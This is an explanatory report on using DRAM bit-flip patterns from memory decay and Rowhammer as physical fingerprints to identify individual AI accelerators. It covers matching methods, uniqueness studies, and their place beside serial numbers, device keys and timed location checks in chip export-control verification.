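# DRAM bit-flip fingerprints as identifiers for AI accelerators: uniqueness, stability and resistance to tampering

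## What is a DRAM bit-flip fingerprint?

A DRAM bit-flip fingerprint is a record of the places where a particular piece of computer memory tends to lose data. DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) is the usual working memory in phones, laptops and servers. AI accelerators (processors built to train or run AI models, such as data-centre GPUs, together with their attached memory) also use it. A modern DRAM chip holds billions of cells, and small manufacturing variations leave some weaker than the rest. Under stress, a weak cell can change from 0 to 1, or from 1 to 0, without any program writing to it, which is called a bit flip. The weak cells are in different places in each chip, even among chips of the same model, so their positions can help a verifier (a regulator, inspector, manufacturer or cloud provider) recognise one device among many that look identical.

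### Cells, rows and refresh

Each DRAM cell has a capacitor that holds electric charge and a transistor that works as a switch. A charged capacitor represents one value of the bit and an empty one represents the other. The cells form a grid. A wire called the wordline switches on all the transistors in one row at once, and wires called bitlines, which run along the columns, carry the charge to sense amplifiers, which turn a faint voltage into a clear 0 or 1. A grid of rows and columns that works as one unit is called a bank. *Read Disturbance in High Bandwidth Memory* (Olgun, Osseiran and colleagues, 2023) reports tests on chips of HBM2, a stacked type of DRAM. Each bank in these chips has 16,384 rows of 8,192 cells, and a single stack has roughly 34 billion cells.

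The charge leaks away through the transistor even when the switch is off, and also along other paths, such as the material between cells. The memory controller therefore has to refresh the whole memory repeatedly, usually every 32 or 64 milliseconds. It opens each row in turn, and the sense amplifiers top up whatever charge remains. According to *Experimental Characterization, Optimization, and Recovery of Data Retention Errors* (2018), the vast majority of cells keep their data well beyond the 64 milliseconds that DRAM standards specify, so only a weak minority need such frequent refreshes.

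Xiong, Schaller and colleagues (2016) explain in *Run-Time Accessible DRAM PUFs in Commodity Devices* that some cells store a 1 as charge and others store a 0 as charge. An empty capacitor has no charge to lose, so a weak cell can be detected only if it starts out charged. Two measurements of the same chip that begin with different data will therefore reveal different weak cells.

### Why the weak cells differ from chip to chip

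Chips of one model share a circuit design, but no factory can make billions of capacitors and transistors exactly alike, and tiny differences in each cell change how fast it leaks charge. *Enabling Effective Error Mitigation in Memory Chips That Use On-Die Error-Correcting Codes* (2022) describes the resulting errors as uncorrelated and uniformly random across the device, and says most cells have a fairly steady retention time, which is how long a cell can hold its data without refresh. A fingerprint needs both properties because randomness distinguishes one chip from another and steadiness lets a verifier find the same pattern again. Some cells have retention times that change unpredictably, which adds noise to any measurement.

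Some of the variation in bit flips comes from a chip's design. Chips of the same design tend to share it, so it does little to tell them apart. In the HBM2 chips that Olgun and colleagues tested on laboratory boards, for example, rows at the end and in the middle of a bank were markedly harder to disturb than the others. The number of flips doesn't help much either, so a fingerprint has to rely on their exact positions. The average share of cells that flipped differed by at most 0.49 percentage points between the six chips, while the gap between channels (sections that operate independently) within one chip reached 0.88 points.

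### Two sources of flips: decay and Rowhammer

The simplest way to expose weak cells is to stop refreshing a region of memory, wait, and see which bits have decayed, or flipped. Xiong and colleagues found that a longer wait adds new flips while most earlier ones remain, so one region can yield a series of nested patterns.

Measuring decay is slow, though, and difficult on a machine that is doing other work. *Improving DRAM Performance, Security, and Reliability* (2021) reports tests on 223 chips of LPDDR4, a low-power DRAM. A measurement took 125.8 seconds on average at 55 °C but 13.4 seconds at 70 °C, because heat makes the cells leak charge faster. Ordinary hardware can suspend refresh only for large regions at a time, and these may contain data the operating system is using. When Xiong and colleagues stopped refresh on one of their boards, an Intel Galileo with DDR3 memory, it crashed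 after about a minute. They prevented this by keeping the rest of the memory refreshed while a reserved region decayed.

The other source is Rowhammer. When a program opens the same memory row many times in quick succession, cells in nearby rows leak faster than usual, and some lose their charge before the next refresh, which flips the bits they store. *RowHammer* (Mutlu and Kim, 2019) reviews the experiments that made the effect known in 2014. Those experiments produced flips in 110 of 129 memory modules for ordinary computers, made by three manufacturers between 2008 and 2014, including every module from 2012 and 2013. The physical cause is not fully settled. At least two large manufacturers have confirmed three candidate mechanisms, one of which is electrical interference between neighbouring wordlines. Rowhammer is best known as a security vulnerability because it lets a program alter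 data it has no permission to touch.

Bit flips are useful for identification because they recur. Mutlu and Kim call them "predictably repeatable", meaning that a cell that has flipped once will very probably flip again under the same treatment. Flips in newer memory are somewhat less predictable. In *FP-Rowhammer* (2023), Venugopalan, Lowe-Power and colleagues tested DDR4 modules in desktop computers and found that the same treatment does not always flip the same set of bits, because some cells flip nearly every time and others only occasionally. They therefore repeated each measurement and recorded how often each cell flipped.

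### From pattern to identity

A measurement of manufacturing variation used as an identity or a key is called a physical unclonable function (PUF). *Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI* (Li and Merchant, 2026) defines PUFs as hardware that responds to an input in a way that is unique to the device, unpredictable and yet repeatable. The input is called the challenge and the output is called the response. In a DRAM PUF, the challenge can be the address of a memory region, plus the waiting time in designs based on decay, and the response is the set of bits that flipped. "Unclonable" means that nobody, including the manufacturer, can practically build a second chip with the same weak cells. Anyone who holds a recorded response can still copy it, because it is ordinary data.

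Recognising a device with a PUF takes two steps. The first is enrolment, a trusted measurement taken when the device's identity is certain and stored as the reference. *Memory-Centric Computing* (Yüksel, Bostancı and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual second step, in which a trusted server later sends the device a challenge and checks the response.

Suppose a memory region has only 64 cells, numbered 1 to 64, and a verifier has enrolled two accelerators of the same model. Some months later, an unlabeled accelerator turns up, and the verifier measures the same region on it.

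| Measurement | Cells that flipped |
|---|---|
| Enrolment of accelerator A | 5, 12, 23, 40, 58 |
| Enrolment of accelerator B | 3, 17, 31, 36, 61 |
| Later measurement of the unlabelled accelerator | 5, 12, 31, 40, 58 |

The new list shares four positions with A and one with B, so the device is very probably A. Cell 23 did not flip this time, and cell 31 flipped for the first time; the overlap with B at 31 is a coincidence. There are about 7.6 million ways to pick five cells out of the 64 in this toy region, and real regions are much larger. In one experiment with DDR2 memory, at least 30,994 of roughly a million cells flipped in every measurement.

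A verifier can recognize an accelerator from its fingerprint even if a few cells are wrong. A single wrong bit makes a cryptographic key useless, so designs that derive keys from a PUF need error correction to turn the noisy response into the same key each time. Much of the published work aims at keys, which place higher demands on the raw pattern than identifying an accelerator does.

### Where the idea came from

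Physical fingerprints of this kind predate their use in memory. *An Overview of DRAM-Based Security Primitives* cites Pappu's 2001 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, on "physical one-way functions", and a silicon version that Gassend and colleagues described a year later. DRAM versions followed about a decade afterwards. The earliest work that Xiong and colleagues cite used a purpose-designed chip with embedded DRAM to guard against counterfeits. Liu and colleagues (2014), in *A Trustworthy Key Generation Prototype Based on DDR3 PUF*, then obtained decay patterns from DDR3 memory, for use in wireless sensors.

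These early designs needed special circuits or laboratory boards. In 2016, Xiong and colleagues measured decay on two unmodified commercial boards, a PandaBoard with DDR2 and an Intel Galileo with DDR3, and could do so while Linux was running. The same group added Rowhammer the following year. *Intrinsic Rowhammer PUFs* (Schaller, Xiong and colleagues, 2019, revised from a 2017 conference paper) presents this as the first constructive use of Rowhammer, which others had studied as a means of attack. Their Rowhammer PUF combined the two sources by hammering rows in a region where refresh was off. On the PandaBoard's DDR2, this produced 2.4 times as many flips in a minute as decay alone. The positions overlapped only in part, so hammering revealed weak cells that decay alone did not. The evaluation covered only one memory region on each of three boards.

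Rowhammer is still rarely used for fingerprinting. Li and Merchant's survey of PUFs that software can read from existing hardware covers 37 designs, of which eight rely on DRAM decay and one, the 2017 design, on Rowhammer. Four others read DRAM faster than its specification allows and use the resulting errors, which cuts the measurement from minutes to milliseconds. Li and Merchant rate decay and Rowhammer as too slow for frequent use and better suited to one-time set-up. But an inspector who checks an accelerator a few times a year could probably wait several minutes.

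### Error correction and built-in defences

The PandaBoard had no error correction, and its DDR2 memory had no protection against Rowhammer. Newer memory often has both, and they make the pattern of weak cells harder to read.

Error-correcting code, or ECC, stores extra bits alongside the data to detect and repair some errors. The common form can repair one flipped bit in a block, and can detect two but not repair them. In DDR4 server memory, it uses eight extra bits for every 64 bits of data. Workstation GPUs such as NVIDIA's RTX A6000 offer the same level of protection for their memory, according to *GPUThor* (2026), and NVIDIA lists single-bit error correction as a feature of its Ampere, Hopper and Blackwell generations. When ECC is on, software that reads the data can't see a flip from a lone weak cell, although the system may log the repair.

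Some chips also have on-die ECC, error correction that runs inside the memory chip. Manufacturers introduced it to hide faulty cells, which become more common as circuits shrink. DDR5 has it, and so does HBM4, a recent generation of stacked memory, according to *Cerberus* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026). On-die ECC hides some bit flips, but it can also add new ones. When two bits in a block fail, a code built to correct one can pick the wrong bit and flip a third. *Bit-Exact ECC Recovery (BEER)* (2020) shows that, as a result, the error positions software sees often don't match the cells that failed. The visible pattern could still be repeatable because the code is fixed, but it would depend on both the weak cells and the code. A verifier can't count on switching the code off, because it engages automatically on Hopper and Blackwell cards that have on-die ECC, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation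 GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*.

Defences against Rowhammer act before a bit flips. The usual one in DDR4 is Target Row Refresh, in which the memory tracks rows that a program opens unusually often and gives their neighbours an extra refresh. Manufacturers do not publish the details, and versions differ. Olgun and colleagues found an undocumented defence of this kind in an HBM2 chip. A Rowhammer fingerprint depends on a flaw that manufacturers are working to remove, so there is less of a pattern to measure each time their defences improve.

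### Memory on the board and memory in the package

Most AI accelerators use one of two kinds of DRAM, GDDR6 or high-bandwidth memory (HBM). GDDR6 comes as separate chips soldered to the circuit board around the processor. HBM is a stack of DRAM dies on top of a base die, with vertical connections through the silicon, and the stacks sit beside the processor in the same package. Both kinds store bits in capacitors that leak and so need refreshing, but a result from one can't be assumed to hold for the other. *GPUHammer* (2025) reported Rowhammer flips on an RTX A6000 with GDDR6 but none on an A100 with HBM2e.

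A DRAM fingerprint identifies the memory rather than the processor, because the pattern comes entirely from weak cells in the DRAM. If someone moves a memory module from one desktop computer to another, its fingerprint moves with it. GDDR6 chips are harder to move, but a workshop with the right equipment can desolder them and fit others. Separating HBM from its processor requires taking apart the package. An accelerator has several memory chips or stacks, each with its own pattern, so a verifier should enrol them separately and check whether only some of them match. A match proves at most that the enrolled memory is present. The verifier must still infer that the enrolled processor is with it, and that inference is safer with HBM than with GDDR6.

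## Why identify individual accelerators, and how is it done now?

The main reason to tell one accelerator from another of the same model is export control. The United States has restricted sales of advanced accelerators to China since October 2022, but officials have no routine way to check where an accelerator ends up. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which US authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business, in October 2026. The indictment alleges that more than $300 million of servers with NVIDIA GPUs went to China through Malaysia and Singapore under false paperwork. In this case and a similar one from 2025, investigators had to work backwards from shipping and payment records, months or years after the goods had left.

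### What an identity is for

The most obvious reason to identify individual accelerators is to trace smuggled ones. If investigators can establish which accelerator they have found, they can look up its original buyer and follow the resales from there. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) relays a Reuters report that US authorities had also secretly put location trackers in some shipments they thought likely to be diverted. But a tracker in a crate can't locate the servers once they have been unpacked.

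A regulator may also want to check that an accelerator sold to, say, a Japanese company is still in Japan. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024), a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), suggests combining location checks with a central registry that lists each accelerator's identifier, buyer and intended location. Mobile networks already do something similar. Every phone has a unique identifying number, and a network can refuse to connect a phone whose number is on a list of stolen phones.

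AI agreements modelled on arms control would need a way to count accelerators. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) cites New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, which provides for 18 inspections a year that focus on counting and checking specific hardware. A count alone isn't enough, because an operator could move accelerators between two data centres and have inspectors count them twice. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests using cameras to detect whether anyone removes, adds or swaps chips.

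*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes two tasks for states: verifying that declared computing is what its owner claims, and verifying that nobody is doing undeclared computing, for example in a hidden data centre. Individual identities help mostly with the second task, and only if the registry starts at the factory. A verifier could then notice that a registered accelerator was missing from every declared site, but would not know to look for one that was never registered. Baker and colleagues are concerned with projects that use thousands of accelerators for months, so a verifier could probably tolerate mistakes about a few of them.

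Cloud providers also want to know which accelerators are in their own racks. Two sources told Reuters that Alphabet tracks its in-house AI chips across its data centres to guard against theft and other security breaches, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. This is fairly easy because the operator and the verifier are the same company. Verification is harder for a cloud customer. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) considers a provider that bills for one accelerator and supplies another, or moves a job to a different machine without telling the customer.

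### Confirming an identity and searching for one

Most of these checks begin with a claimed identity, such as "this is accelerator 4417", and the verifier compares the accelerator only with the record for that number. If customs officers find an accelerator with its label missing, there is no claimed identity, so the verifier has to search the whole registry.

The difference matters a great deal for a noisy physical measurement but hardly at all for serial numbers or keys, because a computer can look up an exact number in a list of any length. Suppose a fingerprinting method wrongly accepts one in a million comparisons between different devices (its false match rate). The table gives the chance that an accelerator will falsely match at least one other device's record, assuming the comparisons are independent.

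| Records compared | Chance of at least one false match |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | about 10% |
| 1,000,000 | about 63% |

A method that is more than good enough for confirming an accelerator's claimed identity may be nearly useless for searching a large registry. Investigators can shorten the search if they know something else about the accelerator, such as its model or year of manufacture.

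### Serial numbers

The basic identifier today is the serial number the manufacturer prints on the equipment. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how an inspection could use it. The company first submits an inventory with serial numbers and a map of its racks. Inspectors then visit, read the numbers on a random sample of devices and compare them with those reported to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that runs US export controls. The paper rates on-site inspections as highly effective, but also as intrusive and labor-intensive.

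A printed serial number identifies only the label it is on, and that label can be moved to other hardware. A 2026 indictment accuses three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle accelerators to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the scheme used non-working replica servers with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers to stand in for equipment that was already gone when the inspection took place. They advise inspectors to check that the equipment works and to look for signs of tampering on the stickers. Checking for a memory fingerprint would have exposed these particular replicas, since a server that doesn't run can't produce one.

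The same weakness affects another of their suggestions, asking owners at short notice to return randomly chosen accelerators. The verifier has to be sure that it received the accelerator it asked for, and not another with the right label.

Software can read identifiers too. Alpay and Alpay recorded an identifier for several of the NVIDIA GPUs they rented, although an ordinary cloud customer may not have access to the serial number. Reading identifiers this way is convenient for stocktaking, but they reach the verifier through software that the operator controls, so a dishonest operator could report different ones.

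### Device keys and remote attestation

A device key is harder to imitate because it never has to leave the chip. The manufacturer gives each accelerator its own secret key and records the matching public key. To check an accelerator's identity, the verifier sends it a new random number, the accelerator signs the number with its secret key, and the verifier checks the signature with the public key. The number changes every time, so an old reply won't pass. This process is called remote attestation, and the device often also uses it to prove which software it is running.

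NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs can already be identified individually through confidential computing, a feature that protects data while the GPU processes it. Each GPU has an identity fused into its hardware and can sign a report on its firmware and configuration. Alpay and Alpay point out that customers cannot check many rented GPUs this way, especially the consumer and workstation models on cheaper cloud marketplaces.

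The other concern is that someone with physical access to an accelerator may be able to extract its key. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) notes that NVIDIA's confidential computing was not designed to resist advanced physical attacks.

### Timing the reply

A key establishes which accelerator answered, but not where it is. Satellite positioning is a poor solution, since the signal may not reach the inside of a data centre and, according to IAPS, equipment costing about $200 can fake it. IAPS therefore favours a delay-based check, which uses the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. A typical version works like this:

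1. The verifier places servers, called landmarks, at known locations.
2. A landmark sends the accelerator a random number and starts a clock.
3. The accelerator signs the number and sends it back.
4. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature.
5. The verifier converts the time into a maximum distance, which gives a circle around the landmark. With several landmarks, the accelerator must be where all the circles overlap.

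Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so each millisecond of response time allows for at most 100 kilometres of distance:

maximum distance in km = 100 × response time in ms

IAPS gives an example based on real network measurements, in which an accelerator is in Tokyo and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. The signal takes 4.665 milliseconds each way, so the accelerator can be no more than 933 kilometres from Osaka, which rules out China. If the buyer had resold it to a company in Shanghai, the signal would have taken 24.24 milliseconds each way, for a maximum distance of 4,848 kilometres. Shanghai is only about 1,400 kilometres from Osaka, but internet traffic rarely takes the direct route. The regulator couldn't prove that the accelerator was in China, but couldn't rule it out either, which would be grounds for an investigation.

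A fast reply is therefore good evidence that whatever answered is nearby, but a slow one proves little, because an operator can always add delay. Reducing delay is much harder, though a radio link can in principle be faster than fibre. The verifier could allow for this by using the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 kilometres per millisecond, which no signal can exceed. But the reply from Tokyo would then allow a distance of about 1,400 kilometres, which would put Shanghai back inside the circle. IAPS estimates that honest accelerators might fail the test more than half the time under the stricter rule.

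The size of the circles depends mostly on how close the landmarks are. Alpay and Alpay used RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of internet measurement probes, to locate a rented B200 to within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre. For an older V100, whose nearest usable probe was farther away, the figure was 270 kilometres. In a test on a machine in Sofia with only 30 landmarks, the smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 kilometres, although this still ruled out nine of eleven false locations.

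Uneven response times are a further difficulty, because the verifier has to set its time limit high enough to accept slow but honest replies. A cheat can use the gap between the slowest and fastest honest replies to hide a detour. Rajaraman and colleagues simulated this for accelerators that reply over 5G. The gap was 39.28 milliseconds on an ordinary connection, enough to hide a detour of about 3,900 kilometres, and 2.60 milliseconds, or 260 kilometres, on a low-delay 5G service. Their design needs a 5G radio inside the accelerator's package, so it would not work for accelerators already in use.

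### When a decoy answers

All these calculations give the distance to whatever device sent the reply. Suppose an operator copies the key of an accelerator registered in Tokyo, leaves the copy on an ordinary computer there and ships the accelerator abroad. The computer replies promptly with a valid signature, and better landmarks would only confirm more precisely that the computer is in Tokyo. If the key existed only inside the accelerator, the computer would have to forward each challenge abroad and wait for the answer, and the delay would show that the signature came from somewhere else.

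The method therefore depends entirely on the identity check. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the only special feature a device needs for location verification is a reliable way to prove its identity. Tee and Happel propose replacing the signature with a fingerprint taken from the processor, which a decoy could not easily reproduce.

A DRAM fingerprint would be an awkward replacement in a timed check, because measuring decay is slow. If the duration of the measurement varied by a hundredth of a second, the uncertainty in distance would be 1,000 kilometres. This uncertainty doesn't matter in an inspection, where the verifier already knows where the accelerator is.

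### Law and practice in December 2026

As of 9 December 2026, Congress was close to requiring some form of tracking for exported accelerators. The main proposal is the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. An early version, which reached the House as an amendment (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), would have required every covered chip to have a mechanism "that permits location verification" before export. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 is looser. According to the text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the mechanism must make it possible to verify whether a product has been illegally diverted, and periodic on-site audits would count. The Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, using techniques already feasible on the date of enactment. This feasibility condition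 favours serial numbers, device keys and timed replies over methods still in the laboratory, such as DRAM fingerprints.

Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, so a company could remove incriminating equipment beforehand. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, objected instead to the bill's tracking mandates, calling them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor and former chip designer, says NVIDIA's representatives privately told him the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). NVIDIA did not respond to requests for confirmation. Independent experts told Reuters in 2025 that they agreed with Foster that much of the necessary technology was already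 in NVIDIA's chips, which is at least consistent with his account.

Security is the other point of dispute. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that mandatory location features could create new vulnerabilities in the chips. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which campaigns for the bill, says the bill's text doesn't require a kill switch or any other mechanism that would hinder a chip's operation. This addresses the fear of remote shutdown, but any new software that accepts outside messages could still contain flaws.

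The Chip Security Act could become law as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach the act and two other chip-export bills to the defence bill. One of the other two would ban sales to China of chips in the class of NVIDIA's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. The negotiated text of the defence bill, *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), is dated 8 December. *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (Techkoll, 2026) confirms that the text includes the Chip Security Act and that both chambers have yet to hold their final votes.

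Existing export rules do little to track individual accelerators. Avellar and Grunewald note that the general record-keeping rules don't cover inventory logs. Only data centres with Validated End User status have to keep such logs and report twice a year. NVIDIA and the server builders are not responsible for what happens after a distributor resells their products, unless they knew the reseller meant to divert them.

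NVIDIA offers fleet-management software that reports the status of a customer's GPUs. An honest company can use it to track its equipment, but it won't catch smugglers, because it is voluntary and, as Rajaraman and colleagues point out, the operator who installs it can also disable or remove it.

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 review of the options by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), favours a central system of timed replies, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. It recommends that one body be responsible for knowing where each chip ought to be, even after several resales. CSET expects such a system to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, but warns that the method has serious shortcomings that have had too little attention.

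### Five tests for an identifier

An identifier for accelerators, whether a sticker, a key or a pattern of weak memory cells, has to pass five tests.

The first requirement for an identifier is uniqueness, meaning that two accelerators of the same model must not pass for each other. The acceptable false match rate depends on whether the verifier is confirming a claimed identity or searching a registry. Manufacturers can make serial numbers and keys unique by never issuing the same one twice, but showing that physical fingerprints are unique requires measuring many devices.

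An identifier also has to be stable. The usual measure is recall, the share of genuine matches that the system recognises. In a data centre with 10,000 accelerators, a recall of 99% would leave about 100 legitimate accelerators unrecognised at each inspection, and someone would have to investigate each one. A stored key either works or doesn't, but heat, years of use and repairs can all change a physical pattern.

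Coverage is the share of accelerators on which an identifier works. Printed serial numbers have very good coverage, since an inspector can read them even when the machine is off. Device keys are unavailable on many consumer and workstation GPUs. A new hardware feature covers only future models, so a method that works through software on existing accelerators has a considerable advantage.

The kind of tampering an identifier must resist depends on its use. An operator who wants to cheat on the checks for a declared accelerator has to fake the right identity, because a missing one would arouse suspicion. A smuggler may only need to erase the identifier. Serial-number stickers offer little protection against either. An identifier doesn't have to be perfect, though, as Avellar and Grunewald argue that a check is worthwhile if it makes evasion sufficiently expensive.

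The last test is cost, which includes staff time and interrupted work as well as equipment. In 2024 IAPS estimated that a basic timed-reply system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. A more recent IAPS estimate, reported in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, is $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, based on 100 to 500 servers that each cost about $25,000 a year. A fingerprint adds the cost of enrolling every accelerator before sale.

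## How are bit flips matched to a device, and how unique are they?

Two measurements of the same memory rarely produce the same list of flipped cells, so a verifier has to decide how similar two lists must be to count as coming from the same device. The fingerprint is unique only if lists from different devices are almost never that similar. Most of the evidence comes from DDR2 and DDR4 memory in development boards, desktop computers and laboratory test rigs.

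### Why the same memory flips different bits

Venugopalan and colleagues hammered one two-megabyte region of a DDR4 module eight times, restoring the data before each attempt. The first attempt flipped 14 bits. The second flipped only two, neither of them among the 14. Of the other six attempts, two flipped nothing and four flipped some of the original 14. This region had unusually few flips (the average in their tests was 711), but it shows that a single measurement can be very misleading.

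One reason a device's bit flips vary between tests is that a memory row's resistance to Rowhammer keeps changing, so the same amount of hammering can flip a cell in one test but not in the next. In *Variable Read Disturbance*, Olgun, Bostancı and colleagues (2025) measured a row's threshold, meaning how much hammering it could take before its first bit flipped. They tested 160 DDR4 chips and four HBM2 chips, and repeated the measurement 100,000 times on one row in each module or HBM2 chip. The threshold usually changed from one measurement to the next, with no pattern they could find. In a wider test with 1,000 measurements per row, a typical row's highest threshold was about 1.2 times its lowest, and the most variable row's was 3.5 times its lowest.

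Olgun and colleagues suspect that the variation comes from microscopic defects near the cell that capture and release electric charge at random, but nobody has confirmed this. The variation was somewhat larger in the more advanced chips, so newer memory may give noisier fingerprints. The thresholds of nearly all the rows clustered around an average, which helps a verifier. No one can predict the next result, but repeated measurements can show how often a cell tends to flip.

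Built-in defences add more noise. Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) point out in *FPHammer* that Target Row Refresh may protect a row in one measurement and miss it in the next. To allow for this, they repeated each measurement up to ten times when using Rowhammer to fingerprint desktop computers with DDR4 memory. One pass took about 128 seconds and ten took about 21 minutes, but two passes were almost as reliable as nine.

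An ordinary program also can't choose which part of the memory it gets, because the operating system decides. Each region has its own pattern of bit flips, so measurements of two regions on the same device would look like measurements of two devices. Venugopalan and colleagues solved this by measuring many regions each time. One gigabyte of memory contains 512 regions of two megabytes. If a program measures 64 of them at random on two occasions, the chance that at least one region appears both times is over 99.9%. An inspector with full control of the machine could instead measure the enrolled region again.

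### The Jaccard index

The usual way to compare two lists of flipped cells is the Jaccard index. It divides the number of cells that flipped in both measurements by the number that flipped in at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Identical lists score 1 and lists with no cells in common score 0. In the earlier example of a 64-cell region, the lists for the unlabelled accelerator and accelerator A share four of the six cells that appear on either list, so the index is 4/6, or 0.67. The lists for the unlabelled accelerator and accelerator B share one cell of nine, so the index is 0.11.

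A verifier could instead count all cells that behaved the same in both measurements, including those that never flipped. The unlabelled accelerator would then agree with A on 62 of 64 cells and with B on 56, or 97% and 88%. Most cells don't flip on any device, so counting them makes all devices look alike. Schaller and colleagues chose the Jaccard index for their Rowhammer PUF because it uses only the positions of the flips.

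The index works well when the pattern is steady. *In-DRAM Signature Generation Using Simultaneous Multiple-Row Activation* (Başer, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) tested a different kind of fingerprint, produced by opening several memory rows at once so that cells with opposite values compete. Across 112 DDR4 chips in ten modules, repeated measurements of the same device had an average index of 0.89 to 0.95, depending on the number of rows, while different devices averaged 0.02 to 0.04. These scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the steadiest group of rows in each part of the memory. The method also needed a laboratory memory controller and worked on chips from only one of the three manufacturers they tried.

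The Jaccard index works poorly for lists of very different lengths. If enrolment finds 1,000 flips and a later measurement finds only 100, the index can't exceed 0.1, even if all 100 are on the original list. Li and colleagues therefore merged several early measurements into one large reference and instead divided the number of shared cells by the length of the new list alone. In this example the score would be 1.

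The researchers first tested this on two Samsung DDR4 modules from the same production batch, measuring each 20 times. The average score was 0.88 when the new list and the reference came from the same module, and 0 when they came from different ones. They then enrolled eight computers with the same model of processor, changed their network addresses, reinstalled the operating system on one, and tried to recognise them again. They matched all eight, although for two of them they had to choose between the same two candidates. One computer scored a perfect 1 from only 40 flips. A more general drawback is that each measurement added to the reference enlarges it, making it more likely to contain another device's flips by chance.

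### Comparing flip probabilities

Both versions of the index give a cell that flipped once by chance the same weight as one that flips every time. FP-Rowhammer, a method by Venugopalan and colleagues, counts how often each cell flips over several rounds of hammering, so cells that flip reliably get more weight. Dividing each cell's count by the total number of flips turns the counts into a probability distribution.

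To compare two of them, FP-Rowhammer uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Let pᵢ be the share of cell i in one measurement, qᵢ its share in the other, and mᵢ the average of the two. Then

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / mᵢ)

where a cell with a share of zero adds nothing to its sum. In words, the formula averages the two distributions, finds how far each one is from that average, and takes the mean of the two results. The scale runs the opposite way from the Jaccard index. Identical distributions score 0, and distributions with no cell in common score 1. *Two tales for a geometric Jensen–Shannon divergence* (2025) notes that this upper limit holds even when the distributions cover different cells. Some related measures become infinite in that case, which would make them useless for noisy flips.

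Suppose a verifier hammers a region eight times at enrolment. Four dependable cells flip every time and four unreliable ones flip once each. At a later inspection, the same four dependable cells flip every time, but four different unreliable cells flip once each. The two lists of flipped cells share four cells out of twelve, so the Jaccard index is 0.33, a poor score for two measurements of the same device.

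The divergence gives a much better result. The dependable cells produce 32 of the 36 flips in both measurements, and their shares don't change, so they add nothing to the distance. Each of the eight unreliable cells appears in only one measurement and adds half its 1/36 share, or 1/72. The total is 8/72, or about 0.11, which is close to a perfect match.

FP-Rowhammer also outperformed the Jaccard method in one comparison on real DDR4 modules. Its recall was 89.93%, against 64.64% for the Jaccard method, and its precision, the share of declared matches that are correct, was 96.33%, against 89.59%. The gap in recall was wider when the processor ran at a lower speed for one of the measurements. But FP-Rowhammer hammered each region four times and the Jaccard method only once, so some of the improvement must come from having more data, and the test doesn't separate this from the effect of the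 formula.

### From three boards to 98 modules

In the earliest uniqueness test of a Rowhammer fingerprint, in 2017, Schaller and colleagues used only three DDR2 PandaBoards. They switched refresh off and took 20 measurements at each setting. At the setting used for the main evaluation, the lowest Jaccard index between two measurements of the same board was 0.9454. Scores between different boards were clearly separate from same-board scores.

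This is much steadier than anything FP-Rowhammer achieved on DDR4, most likely because weak cells had a minute or more to lose their charge without any refresh, in memory that had no defence against Rowhammer. The test is weak evidence of uniqueness, though. Twenty measurements of each board allow 1,200 comparisons between different boards, but these involve only three pairs of boards. More measurements of the same three boards could show that the fingerprint was repeatable, but not how often other boards would resemble one of them.

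FP-Rowhammer, which Venugopalan and colleagues presented at the AsiaCCS security conference in 2025, reports a far larger test, using 98 DDR4 modules in six sets of identical modules. One major manufacturer supplied sets of 36, 35 and 11, and another supplied sets of 10, 4 and 2. The modules had Target Row Refresh but no error correction, and the researchers installed them in 12 Intel desktop computers. Identical modules are the right test for accelerators because a verifier needs to tell apart thousands of devices of the same model.

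The researchers took a reference fingerprint from each module and a second fingerprint within a few hours. They left the modules in place between the two, since removing and refitting a module sharply lowers recall. They then compared the second fingerprints with the references. Each fingerprint covered several regions, and two fingerprints matched if at least one region of one diverged from a region of the other by less than a threshold. The researchers had set the thresholds on a smaller group of modules and didn't need to adjust them as they bought more. Accuracy was 99.91%, precision 100% and recall 97.06%.

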